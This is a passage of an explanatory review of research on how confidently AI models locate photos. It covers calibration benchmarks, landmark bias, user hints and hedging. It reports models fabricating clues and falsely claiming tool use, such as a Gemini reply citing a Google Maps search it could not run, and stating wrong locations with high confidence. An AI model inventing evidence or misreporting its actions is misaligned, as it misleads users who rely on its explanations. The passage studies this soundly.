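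The expected calibration errors (ECE) are also surprisingly low. GPT-4o mini got the phase of day right for 31.6% of photos with an ECE of 5.1 points, so its average confidence can't have been above 37%. That would be very unlike GPT-4.1, whose stated confidence apparently stayed near 96% even on maths problems it mostly got wrong.

One possible explanation is that these scores are not stated confidence. In the prompt they printed, Wasi and colleagues don't ask the model how confident it is. They tell it to answer every item "regardless of certainty" and to return only the list of answers. They describe calibration using "confidence scores" but don't explain where the scores come from. The scores could be the probabilities that a model computed for the tokens of its answer, in which case they reveal little about what a chatbot would tell a user who asked how sure it was.

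In a breakdown by season, all ten models listed score exactly 0% on autumn photos, which make up over a quarter of the collection. Wasi and colleagues take this as a systematic failure to recognise autumn. But if Llama 3.2 90B got no autumn photo right, its accuracy on the other three seasons would put it at 39% overall, not the 45% in the main results. A step in the grading may have failed to match "autumn" with "fall". If the calibration figures depend on the same step, the season ECE is wrong too.

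### Models with too little confidence

*GeoGuessBench*, a small online project without peer review, published results for 15 models in March 2026. For each place, a model got four Street View images, facing north, east, south and west, and had to return coordinates, a country, its reasoning and a confidence from 0 to 100. About half the places were meant to be hard, such as unmarked rural roads. According to the project's summary, the models' stated confidence averaged 84% and they were accurate 87% of the time, which would make them slightly underconfident as a group.

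The average hides large differences between models. The table compares each model's average confidence with its accuracy on countries.

| Model | Average confidence | Country right | Difference | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 95% | +3 points | 1.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 90% | +10 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 69% | 93% | −24 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 84% | −15 | 35.4 |
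| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 72% | −10 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 66% | +20 | 22.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 53% | +21 | 29.6 |

Someone comparing answers from different models by their confidence could be badly misled. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more confident than o3 on average, but it named the wrong country for nearly half the places, compared with 7% for o3.

Wasi and colleagues' calibration table also includes GPT-4o mini. The model's accuracy and ECE for countries imply that its average confidence was at most 58%, whereas its stated confidence in GeoGuessBench averaged 86%. The photos were different, but a gap this large adds to the suspicion that Wasi and colleagues measured something other than stated confidence.

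The main fault of GeoGuessBench is that a single confidence figure covers both the coordinates and the country, and the website never defines "accurate". The word can't simply mean that the country was right, because the 15 models named the right country 79.5% of the time on average, well below the reported accuracy of 87%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE is also too low for that definition. With 100% confidence and 90% of countries right, it would be about 10 points, but the published value is 7.5. The published figures must therefore use a more lenient test, at least for this model. If "accurate" is taken to mean that the country was right, the 15 models as a group go from 3 points underconfident to about 4 points overconfident.

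Low average confidence also doesn't explain the whole ECE of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 had been right about every place, its average confidence of 69% would have been only 31 points too low, which is less than its ECE of 35.4. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the model must have been overconfident in some groups of answers and underconfident in others. The same calculation applies to GPT-5.2. Adding a fixed number of points to the stated confidence can't correct errors like these.

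The sample was small. The website gives the number of places as 100 in one passage and 73 in another, and each model saw each place once. With 73 places, Claude Haiku 4.5's country accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points, so its 21-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's 10-point gap could more easily be due to chance. The project also left out replies that its software couldn't read, which were more common for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro. If those replies came mostly from hard scenes, leaving them out would make these models look more accurate than they are and exaggerate o3's underconfidence.

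Gemini 3 Pro has by far the best ECE, but this may be due more to its accuracy than to any ability to judge its own answers. Its average confidence was 98%, barely above the 97% of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less accurate and got the country right for only 88% of places. A model that states 98% for every photo will look well calibrated on places it usually gets right, but would be badly overconfident on photos with few clues. Average confidence can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro states lower confidence when a scene is hard.

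### Confidence on a scale from 1 to 5

In *From Pixels to Places*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Their benchmark, IMAGEO-Bench, includes 6,152 street photos from 123 countries. It also includes 2,929 photos that Google Maps users took of businesses and sights in the United States, many of them indoors, and 220 private photos that can't have been in the models' training data.

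Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest confidence ratings and o3 the lowest, even though their accuracy on the street photos was similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92.4% of countries right with a median error of 4.2 km, and o3 got 88.7% right with a median error of 8.2 km. In GeoGuessBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence averaged 100% and o3's averaged 69%. The same difference appeared in two tests with different photos and different scales, which suggests that stated confidence depends heavily on the model, not just on how much evidence the photo contains.

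A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so nobody can check directly whether it is too high. But Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku were each generally more accurate when they gave higher ratings. The ratings are less helpful for choosing between models, and Li and colleagues warn against treating confidence alone as a sign of accuracy.

### Tests of newer models

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the newest model in GeoGuessBench. The main location tests of later models, such as Epoch AI's *GeoBench* and Anthropic's test on Flickr photos, measure accuracy but not calibration. The 95% confidence intervals in *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, Anthropic's chart of its Flickr results, show how precisely the test measured each median error, not how sure a model was about any photo.

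Newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview are more accurate, which should reduce overconfidence if their stated confidence stays at the level of older models. But if confidence rises along with accuracy, the gap between the two could stay the same.

### Right about the country, wrong about the pin

Not every model is overconfident about which country a photo was taken in. In GeoGuessBench, average confidence was above country accuracy for ten of the 15 models, equal to it for Gemini 3 Flash, and below it for o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The most overconfident were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are small, inexpensive models. The four underconfident models include some of the most accurate.

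Accuracy falls when the answer has to be more specific. Wasi and colleagues separated their results by the main clue in each photo. When that clue was architecture, GPT-5 mini named the right country 79.2% of the time but gave coordinates within 200 km of the true location only 47.0% of the time, so a single confidence figure couldn't have matched both. When the main clue was natural scenery, the two accuracies were 52.3% and 24.6%.

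Confidence in a city would be even harder to justify. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in Li and colleagues' test, got 44.1% of cities right on street photos, and o3 got 42.0%. Every model in GeoGuessBench had an average confidence of at least 62%. If taken as confidence in the city, those percentages would probably be too high even for o3, which was 24 points underconfident about countries. This comparison can't show the size of the error because it combines two sets of photos. It also depends on how strictly the grader treats names, since half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pins were within 4.2 km of the true location even though it named the right city less than half the time.

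Neither GeoGuessBench nor Li and colleagues asked the models for separate confidence figures for naming the right country, naming the right city and placing the photo within a stated distance of its true location. Most of these models are probably overconfident about the exact location, but this is inferred from their accuracy and was not measured.

The choice of photos probably also hides some overconfidence. Li and colleagues removed street photos without signs or other clear clues, and Anthropic similarly removed photos it judged impossible to locate. A model that stated 90% confidence in a city for such a photo would be badly overconfident, but a test that excludes these photos can't detect the error.

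## Why a wrong location is stated with confidence

Some photos contain too few clues for anyone to place them, so models will always get some locations wrong. That doesn't explain why they state wrong locations so confidently. Researchers have pointed to how developers grade models, models' tendency to guess famous places and invent evidence, and the influence of any location the user mentions. However, most of their experiments measured location errors, and only a few measured confidence.

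### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The appearance of an ordinary side street is partly arbitrary in the same way, but the result doesn't carry over directly to photos, because a street the model has never seen may still have recognizable road markings or roof tiles.

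Developers then train the model further and test it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Suppose two models each recognize 60 of 100 photos. Model A answers "I don't know" for the other 40, while model B guesses and gets ten of them right. B wins by 70 points to 60, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and A gave none. If developers choose and tune their models by such scores, they will end up with models like B.

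The same grading favours specific answers over vague ones. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a bluffing student who writes "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". If a grader wants the city where a photo was taken, "somewhere in northern Portugal" gets no points even if it is true, but "Porto" might get one.

This argument explains why models guess, but not why they state high confidence in their guesses. Model B could attach "25% sure" to each of its 40 guesses and still score 70, because the grader scores only the answer. Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining leaves a model roughly calibrated, in a limited statistical sense, in the probabilities it gives to pieces of text. If so, much of the overconfidence must come from later training or from how a model turns those probabilities into a percentage.

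After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate replies and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that RLHF rewards confident replies whether or not they are right. That would directly explain a confident tone, but the paper doesn't test the claim on photos. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced some kinds of false statement. Both could be true, since a model can make fewer errors and still sound surer of those that remain.

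The incentive argument comes from theory. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala describes his work with Kalai as "entirely theoretical". Models also vary more than the argument would suggest, given that their developers presumably all cared about benchmarks. o3 was 24 points underconfident about countries in GeoGuessBench, and Grok 4.3 declined most of the coordinate tasks set by Mao and colleagues even though each refusal scored zero.

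### The pull of famous places

One photo in Anthropic's geolocation test showed a pub called the Stag's Head, which Claude Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had larger median errors on the whole test, both leaned toward a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 chose Wellington, more than 11,000 km from Cape Town. Opus 5's reasoning became confused, and it chose Melbourne, Australia. Someone who saw only Opus 5's final coordinates could not have known that its reasoning was confused.

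The Ferris wheel at Noordwijk caused a similar mistake. In Bellingcat's first round of tests, according to GIJN, most of the older GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models recognized the Netherlands but not the town, and many chose Scheveningen. Scheveningen's wheel is on a pier, but the one in the photo visibly stood behind dunes. Two GPT-5 versions chose a beach in France, which is harder to explain this way because GIJN's account doesn't mention a well-known French wheel that they might have confused with this one.

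Guessing a famous place is often sensible. Suppose that of every 100 photos of a pub called the Stag's Head, 90 show the one in New Zealand. A model that always answers "New Zealand, 90%" is perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong about every photo of the other pubs. The model is overconfident if a photo also shows, say, a South African number plate and it still gives New Zealand 90%.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, tried to measure this effect, which they call landmark bias. Their examples include a replica of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas and a statue of the Loch Ness Monster in Newport, in the United States. For each photo, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to place names in three versions: the whole image, the image with the landmark covered, and the landmark alone. The most probable answer for the landmark alone, such as Paris for the tower, is the one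 that the landmark suggests. They then calculated two quantities:

bias intensity = log P(suggested place | whole image) − log P(suggested place | landmark covered)

bias harmfulness = log [P(true place) / P(suggested place)] with the landmark covered − the same quantity for the whole image

Suppose a model gives Las Vegas 40% and Paris 10% when the tower is covered, but Las Vegas 5% and Paris 80% when it is visible. Showing the tower makes Paris eight times as probable, so the bias intensity is ln 8, or about 2.1. The odds of Las Vegas over Paris fall from 4:1 to 1:16, a 64-fold change, so the bias harmfulness is ln 64, or about 4.2.

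Zhou and colleagues used these measures to select 3,000 photos in which a landmark was both influential and misleading. The photos show that a single feature can greatly increase a model's probability for the wrong place. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected only photos with this problem. The measures also use the model's internal probabilities, which may differ from the percentage it would output as its confidence.

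Accuracy on the collection is weaker evidence of the bias. GPT-4o placed 30.5% of the photos within 25 km and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B placed 16.8%, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign of landmark bias. But the same Qwen model did worse on an ordinary, more varied set of Flickr photos, placing 11.5% within that distance. One older system, TransLocator, has the same three scores on both sets, which looks like a copying error.

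### Invented evidence

Models usually explain their choice of location, and a detailed explanation makes an answer more convincing. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested how good these explanations are. They had three top GeoGuessr players, including the world champion Radu Casapu, write 800 explanations for 500 Street View scenes. All three players explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

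A language model then compared each point in a model's explanation with the expert's explanation, and each of the expert's points with the model's explanation. The resulting F1 score, from 0 to 100, is high only if the model's explanation contains most of the expert's points and few others. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues asked a language model to write an explanation given only the city and country, without the photo.

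| Who wrote the explanation | Agreement with an expert (F1) | Country right |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Model told the location but not shown the photo | 18.1 | – |

Among the large commercial models, better explanations didn't go with better answers. GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 score for its explanations but the lowest country accuracy of the four in the table. The small open models scored only four to six points higher than the model that answered without seeing the photos.

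Talreja and colleagues then read low-scoring explanations to find what went wrong. Models identified buildings as particular industrial complexes in a different country and reported road-sign text in a specific language without support from the photo. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine, but its explanation relied on blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, supposedly the start of the town name Zolotonosha, and on a Google Maps search it couldn't run. Talreja and colleagues cite this reply as an example of invented evidence and false claims of tool use. Other explanations relied on real but weak clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a roadside post as proof that a scene in Czechia was in Germany, and Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia.

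The models' explanations tended to start from a conclusion and then add support for it. The experts instead worked from broad clues to narrow ones. Talreja and colleagues had instructed them to describe how much each clue proved and to make the uncertainty in their conclusion clear. In one example, the expert gives a different degree of confidence for each level of detail, being 100% sure of Argentina, calling the Córdoba mountains likely, and naming one provincial road as a good fit.

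A detailed explanation is weak evidence that a location is right, because a model can write one equally well for a wrong location. If a model gets 70 of 100 locations right and supplies a fluent list of clues for all 100, the lists can't help a reader find the 30 errors. The model without a photo still wrote explanations, using only the place name.

Individual clues can still be useful if the reader checks that they are in the photo, which takes no expertise, and that they rule out other places, which the German-looking post did not. Invented text on a sign fails the first check, but a reader who doesn't enlarge the photo may find it the most persuasive clue.

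Invented evidence could also raise a model's stated confidence. A model that writes its explanation before its percentage bases the percentage partly on that text, including any street sign it made up. Talreja and colleagues didn't test this. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* suggests that stated confidence is largely detached from reasoning. If so, invented clues may mislead readers more than they inflate the percentage.

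The study also gives no figure for how often models invent clues. The F1 score measures agreement with one expert's choice of clues, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other. On a typical explanation, the automatic judge's score differed from the human graders' by about 12 points. The commercial models are all within four points of each other, so their ranking could easily change.

### Hints from the user

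People who ask a chatbot about a photo often mention roughly where they were. Zhang and Wang (2026) began their *GeoContext* study after one of them photographed a building on a trip and a model identified it as a more famous building a few hundred metres away. They collected street-level photos from 109 sites in 30 cities, avoiding the best-known landmarks, and tested five models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

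In the first of Zhang and Wang's two tasks, the user writes "I took this photo near X" and asks where that was. X is a real place between 0.5 and 6 km from where the photo was taken. They kept the photo the same and changed only X to see how far the answer moved with the hint. They also rated how often people would use each place to say where they are, from landmarks that everyone uses to places that almost nobody mentions.

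The models gave the hint itself as their answer in 24.6% of replies. This share varied little with distance, at 27.4% for hints 0.5–1.5 km away, 22.1% for 1.5–3 km and 24.6% for 3–6 km. But errors grew with distance. In the trend Zhang and Wang fitted, moving the hint from 0.5 km to 6 km away multiplied the error by 2.8.

The models also repeated obscure places about as often as well-known ones, 22.9% versus 24.4% of the time. Zhang and Wang treat this as a failure, because a model can estimate from a name how commonly people use it to give directions. The criticism seems unfair for this test, which offered obscure and well-known places at the same range of distances, so the name gave little information about how far away the place was. The prompt didn't give the distance either, so a model could detect that a hint was far off only by recognizing the scene.

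Zhang and Wang grouped the sites by how well the models located them without a hint. They call the 44 sites where at least half of the answers were within 1 km "legible" and the other 65 "illegible". For each answer, they divided the error distance by the distance from the site to the hint. A ratio of 1 means the answer was as far from the true location as the hint was.

| Distance from site to hint | Median ratio, illegible sites | Median ratio, legible sites |
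|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

The models named the hint in only 29.6% of replies at illegible sites, so Zhang and Wang overstate their result when they conclude that "the answer is the hint" there. If some answers are closer to the site than the hint and a similar number are farther away, the repeated hints fall in the middle and the median is 1.00. The table does show that the hint mattered much less where the models could recognize the scene.

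Using a true hint is reasonable. Across all sites, a nearby hint raised the share of answers within 1 km by 5 to 19 points for four of the five models, partly because the hint itself was often within 1 km. The exception, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did about 8 points worse at legible sites with a nearby hint than without one, even after Zhang and Wang corrected for having used the no-hint answers to sort the sites.

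They also added a warning that the user's location might be wrong and that the model should rely mainly on the photo. Models then repeated the hint less often, with the share falling from 29.4% to 21.0% at illegible sites and from 18.7% to 12.6% at legible ones. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points at legible sites but only 0.5 points at illegible ones, and the smaller gain could be chance. Distrusting the hint helps only if the photo contains better evidence of the location. The warning also made answers slightly vaguer, as the share identifying a building that could be located fell from 27.9% to 24.7%.

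Asking for more reasoning didn't clearly improve accuracy. Three of the models had to fill in a checklist of infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain before answering. They completed it almost every time, but their accuracy didn't change at illegible sites, and the 1-point gain at legible ones could be due to chance.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect on how specific the answers were. When the prompt allowed "unknown", 43.6% of replies named no building. The main prompt banned "unknown" and told the model to "commit to a specific name even when unsure" and express any doubt in separate confidence scores. With that prompt, only 1.6% of replies named no building. The models had no new information about the photos, so the extra names came from the instruction. Anyone who saw the name without the score could mistake a forced guess for an identification.

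This result also qualifies the argument about incentives, because whatever their training rewarded, the models often declined to name a building when the answer format explicitly allowed them to decline. The first task doesn't show whether a hint makes a model more confident, because the published results compare locations but not confidence scores.

### Confirming a false location

Zhang and Wang's second task examined confidence. A model was given a photo and the claim that it was taken within 150 metres of a named place, then answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. The false claims named places between 150 metres and 6 km from where the photo was taken. A delivery company might use such a check to confirm a drop-off.

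Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that always answers no gets every false claim right. Zhang and Wang instead used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims the model accepts, and F is the share of false claims it accepts. z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model accepts true and false claims equally often, d′ is 0. A model that accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a d′ of about 1, which Zhang and Wang treat as the minimum for usable discrimination.

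| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′, place 150–300 m away | d′, place 3–6 km away | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
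| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |
| All replies | 69.9% | 37.7% | 0.33 | 1.20 | 83.8% |

No model reached a d′ of 1 when the named place was 150–300 m from the true location. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, but its published figures imply that it accepted about 79% of these false claims, against 93% of true ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected far more claims, both true and false. Since roughly nine in ten claims in the test were false, Opus 5 would score well above Gemini on plain accuracy, although Gemini was better at telling true claims from false ones at every distance.

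When models wrongly accepted a claim, they gave a confidence of 0.8 or more 83.8% of the time. Whether this shows overconfidence depends on how many of their confident acceptances were wrong. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the models would accept about 70 of the true claims and 38 of the false ones, and they would give a confidence of at least 0.8 for 32 of those 38. Even if they were that confident about all 70 true claims, only 70 of 102 confident acceptances, or 69%, would be right, which is below the 80% or more that their confidence implies. The test itself had more false claims than true ones, so the share there would be much lower.

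A company couldn't solve the problem of false acceptances by ignoring low-confidence answers, because the median confidence was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the median for false acceptances was also 0.95. Claude Opus 5 looks much better, with high confidence in only 9.8% of its false acceptances, but Zhang and Wang tested it on fewer claims because of its cost, and the published rates imply that the 9.8% is about four replies out of 41.

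The photos influenced the answers. When Zhang and Wang swapped in a photo from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of claims, and with a plain grey image they accepted none. Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepted 18.1% of claims with the wrong continent's photo, so it apparently relied heavily on the place name. The pooled result is inconclusive by the standard Zhang and Wang set in advance, because they required a d′ above 1.5 for the most distant places and the models reached 1.20. Zhang and Wang report no human results, and many people would struggle to tell two places 200 m apart from a single photo. But a person who couldn't tell would have reason to give a confidence near 0.5, which the models rarely did when they accepted a false claim.

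## Hedging words and less specific answers

A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably". It shows that an answer may be wrong, but not which part. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example of a model that answers "probably March 10, 1879" for Albert Einstein's date of birth. He was born on 14 March 1879, so only the day is wrong, but "probably" applies to the month and year as well. Similarly, the doubt in "Probably Rua das Flores, Porto" could be about the street, the city or the country.

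A model can also express doubt by giving a less specific answer, such as "1879" instead of an exact date or "northern Portugal" instead of a street. Less specific answers are more likely to be true but less informative. Researchers call the level of detail in an answer its granularity. Almost all the research on hedges and granularity uses written questions about facts, so its results apply to photos only by analogy.

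### Testing a hedge against repeated answers

A hedge contains no percentage to compare with accuracy. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared it with the model's own consistency instead. A model answers a factual question, such as when Barack Obama was born, and then answers it 20 more times with some randomness. A second model counts how many of the new answers contradict the first. If five of the 20 do, the model's confidence in its first answer is 75%. The second model also estimates how likely a reader would think the first answer is, judging only by its wording. Yona and colleagues call this estimate decisiveness. For a reply that makes one claim, the score is

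faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If the model's confidence is 75%, an unhedged "1961" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.75. "Probably 1961" scores a perfect 1 if readers take "probably" to mean 75%. Hedging an answer that the model always repeats also lowers the score, because it reduces decisiveness but not confidence.

This test differs from calibration because it ignores whether the answer is true. A model that gives the same wrong date 21 times without hedging counts as perfectly faithful.

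To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges then gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models of the time didn't hedge at all and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if unsure, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 and GPT-4 0.63 on one of the two question sets, but every other result stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge answers they would contradict on another try.

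In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express doubt, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple instruction for each set. The exact wording of the instruction hardly mattered. Decisiveness and confidence were statistically significantly correlated in only two of the 16 models. Telling models in a longer prompt to reflect on their own confidence raised the score by up to 61%.

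### The same hedge on every answer

If a model begins every answer with "probably", the word doesn't help readers choose which answers to check, just as a constant confidence of 63% didn't help the editor in the earlier example. A hedge is informative only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Suppose a model locates 100 photos and hedges half of its answers. If 40% of the hedged answers and 80% of the others are right, readers can find more errors by checking the hedged answers first. If both groups are right 60% of the time, the hedges don't help readers find errors.

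A model can get a high average faithfulness score by hedging every answer the same way. Suppose it always says "maybe" and readers take that to mean 50%. If its confidence ranges from 0 to 100% and every level counts equally, the average gap is 25 points and the score is 0.75. That is higher than Gemini Ultra's 0.70 and all the averages that Liu and colleagues obtained with simple instructions. Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness scores 0.5, but a level drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would average about 0.67. A score of 0.6 is therefore less impressive than the 0.5 baseline suggests. The correlation between wording and consistency is better evidence that a model hedges in the right places.

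Varying the hedge helps only if different words go with different levels of confidence, though the words needn't match ordinary usage. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% consistent, regular users could learn what the word meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average consistency in the sentences that contained it.

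The averages for different hedges were close together. Their standard deviation was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If GPT-5's mean were 80%, the averages for its hedges would typically differ from that by about 13 points. Strong models may be consistent most of the time, which would narrow the spread, but Liu and Cohan found that consistency on single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 100%.

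Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across question sets. However, much of this agreement arose because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between question sets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges at all, but much less from whether it says "likely" or "possibly".

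What a hedge means also depends on the subject. Suppose someone learned from one set of questions how consistent GPT-5 is when it uses each expression. Their estimates of its consistency would be off by an average of 11 points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on questions from another set. Experience with a chatbot's "likely" on history questions may therefore be a poor guide to the same word in its answers about photos.

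### How readers interpret probability words

Decisiveness depends on the reader, and readers disagree about what hedging words mean. Yona and colleagues checked their automatic judge against a survey in which people gave the probability they associated with phrases such as "highly likely". People's answers for each phrase varied, and the judge's scores generally fell in line with them. Liu and colleagues later added hedges to 300 answers and compared automatic scores with people's average ratings. The correlation was only 0.21 for the judging set-up from 2024, compared with 0.67 for their own. The early faithfulness scores may therefore be a rough guide to what readers would have understood.

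*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents the confidence that a hedge conveys as a distribution instead of a single number. A single number can hide miscalibration. Suppose half of a model's readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half take it to mean 80%. If 70% of the answers it calls "likely" are right, the word is calibrated on average but 10 points off for every reader. Liu and Cohan add that people's use of such words varies with culture, language and context, which matters for a chatbot with users worldwide.

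People can misunderstand percentages, as the confusion over a 30% chance of rain showed, and words have some advantages. Yona and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that expressing doubt in words can reduce people's over-reliance on a model. Words can also give the reason for the doubt, such as a sign that is too blurred to read.

Working out the confidence before choosing the words can improve hedges. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give each sentence a confidence score that matches its consistency. Another model then rewrites the reply with a hedge suited to each score. People preferred these hedges to those of the strongest earlier method in 96% of comparisons, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Those comparisons concern style, and the hedges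 can be no more accurate than the scores they are based on.

### Answers at several levels of detail

In December 2023, ChatGPT gave several birth dates for a man named Mark Bils, including March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. He was born on December 1, 1958, so ChatGPT had the year right each time but not the full date. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that ordinary tests underestimate models' knowledge because they mark the answer "1958" as wrong, just as they do the incorrect full dates.

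One dataset contains 12,452 questions with about three acceptable answers each, from specific to general. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, these are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any level. It gets a separate score for informativeness, which is 1 for the most specific level and falls by a constant factor with each step down. The factor is a free choice, so the score can't be used to determine how much a county is worth compared with a town.

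Yona and colleagues also proposed response aggregation, a way to produce such answers. The model answers a question several times, and a language model then finds the most specific statement consistent with all the answers. For example, the answers Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become "Germany". If the answers share nothing useful, the result is "I don't know".

They tested this on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The medium-sized version got 50% of answers wrong when it answered normally. Letting it say "I don't know" and aggregating its responses each cut the errors to between 35% and 37%. But with aggregation, it declined only about 7% of questions, compared with 20% when it could say "I don't know", and about 20% of its answers were correct but less specific, compared with 5%. It could evidently give useful partial answers to many of the questions it would otherwise have declined.

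Some of those answers may be easy guesses. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person. A model can make a similar guess from Cyrillic signs in a photo, although that guess is based on evidence in the image.

### Training a model to stop at the level it knows

Aggregation requires many answers to every question. Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose the right level in a single answer. They took 1,640 well-known people from a Wikipedia list and asked when and where they were born and died. Each model went through the same procedure:

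1. The model answers each question 20 times.
2. Software places every answer in a hierarchy. Dates run from day through month, year and decade to century, and places from city through region and country to continent.
3. The software picks the most specific value shared by at least 16 of the 20 answers. If 20 birth dates disagree on the day but 17 fall in 1879, the value is 1879.
4. The software rewrites some of the model's own answers to give only that value. If no value reaches 16 and at least 16 answers were usable, the new answer is "I don't know".
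5. The model trains on these rewritten answers.

The model learns to repeat what it already says consistently, whether or not it is true. (About 5% of the training weight came from other questions, for which Ellinger and Groh checked whether the model could pick out a correct answer from 20 wrong ones.)

The examples show both the benefit and the risk of less specific answers. Before training, Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models, gave April 20, 1991 as the date of the film director David Lean's death. After training, it gave April 1991, which is right, as he died on April 16. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but the untuned model gave the year 1898 in all 20 sampled answers, and the trained model also answered "1898".

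### When the extra detail is worth the risk

Accuracy alone would reward a model for answering every date question with a century. Ellinger and Groh instead use a score they call utility. A wrong answer gets −1, no answer gets 0, and a right answer gets its information gain G, which depends on how far it narrows the possibilities:

G = log(initial range / remaining range) / log(initial range / smallest range)

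For dates, the range starts at 1,000 years and can shrink to one day, or 1/365 of a year. A correct year narrows the range to one year, so it scores log(1,000) / log(365,000) ≈ 0.54. For places, the range is the number of cities still possible, starting from the 1,092 in the dataset.

| Date | Gain if right | Place | Gain if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | Continent | 0.18 |
| Decade | 0.36 | Country | 0.51 |
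| Year | 0.54 | Region | 0.80 |
| Month | 0.73 | City | 1 |
| Day | 1 | | |

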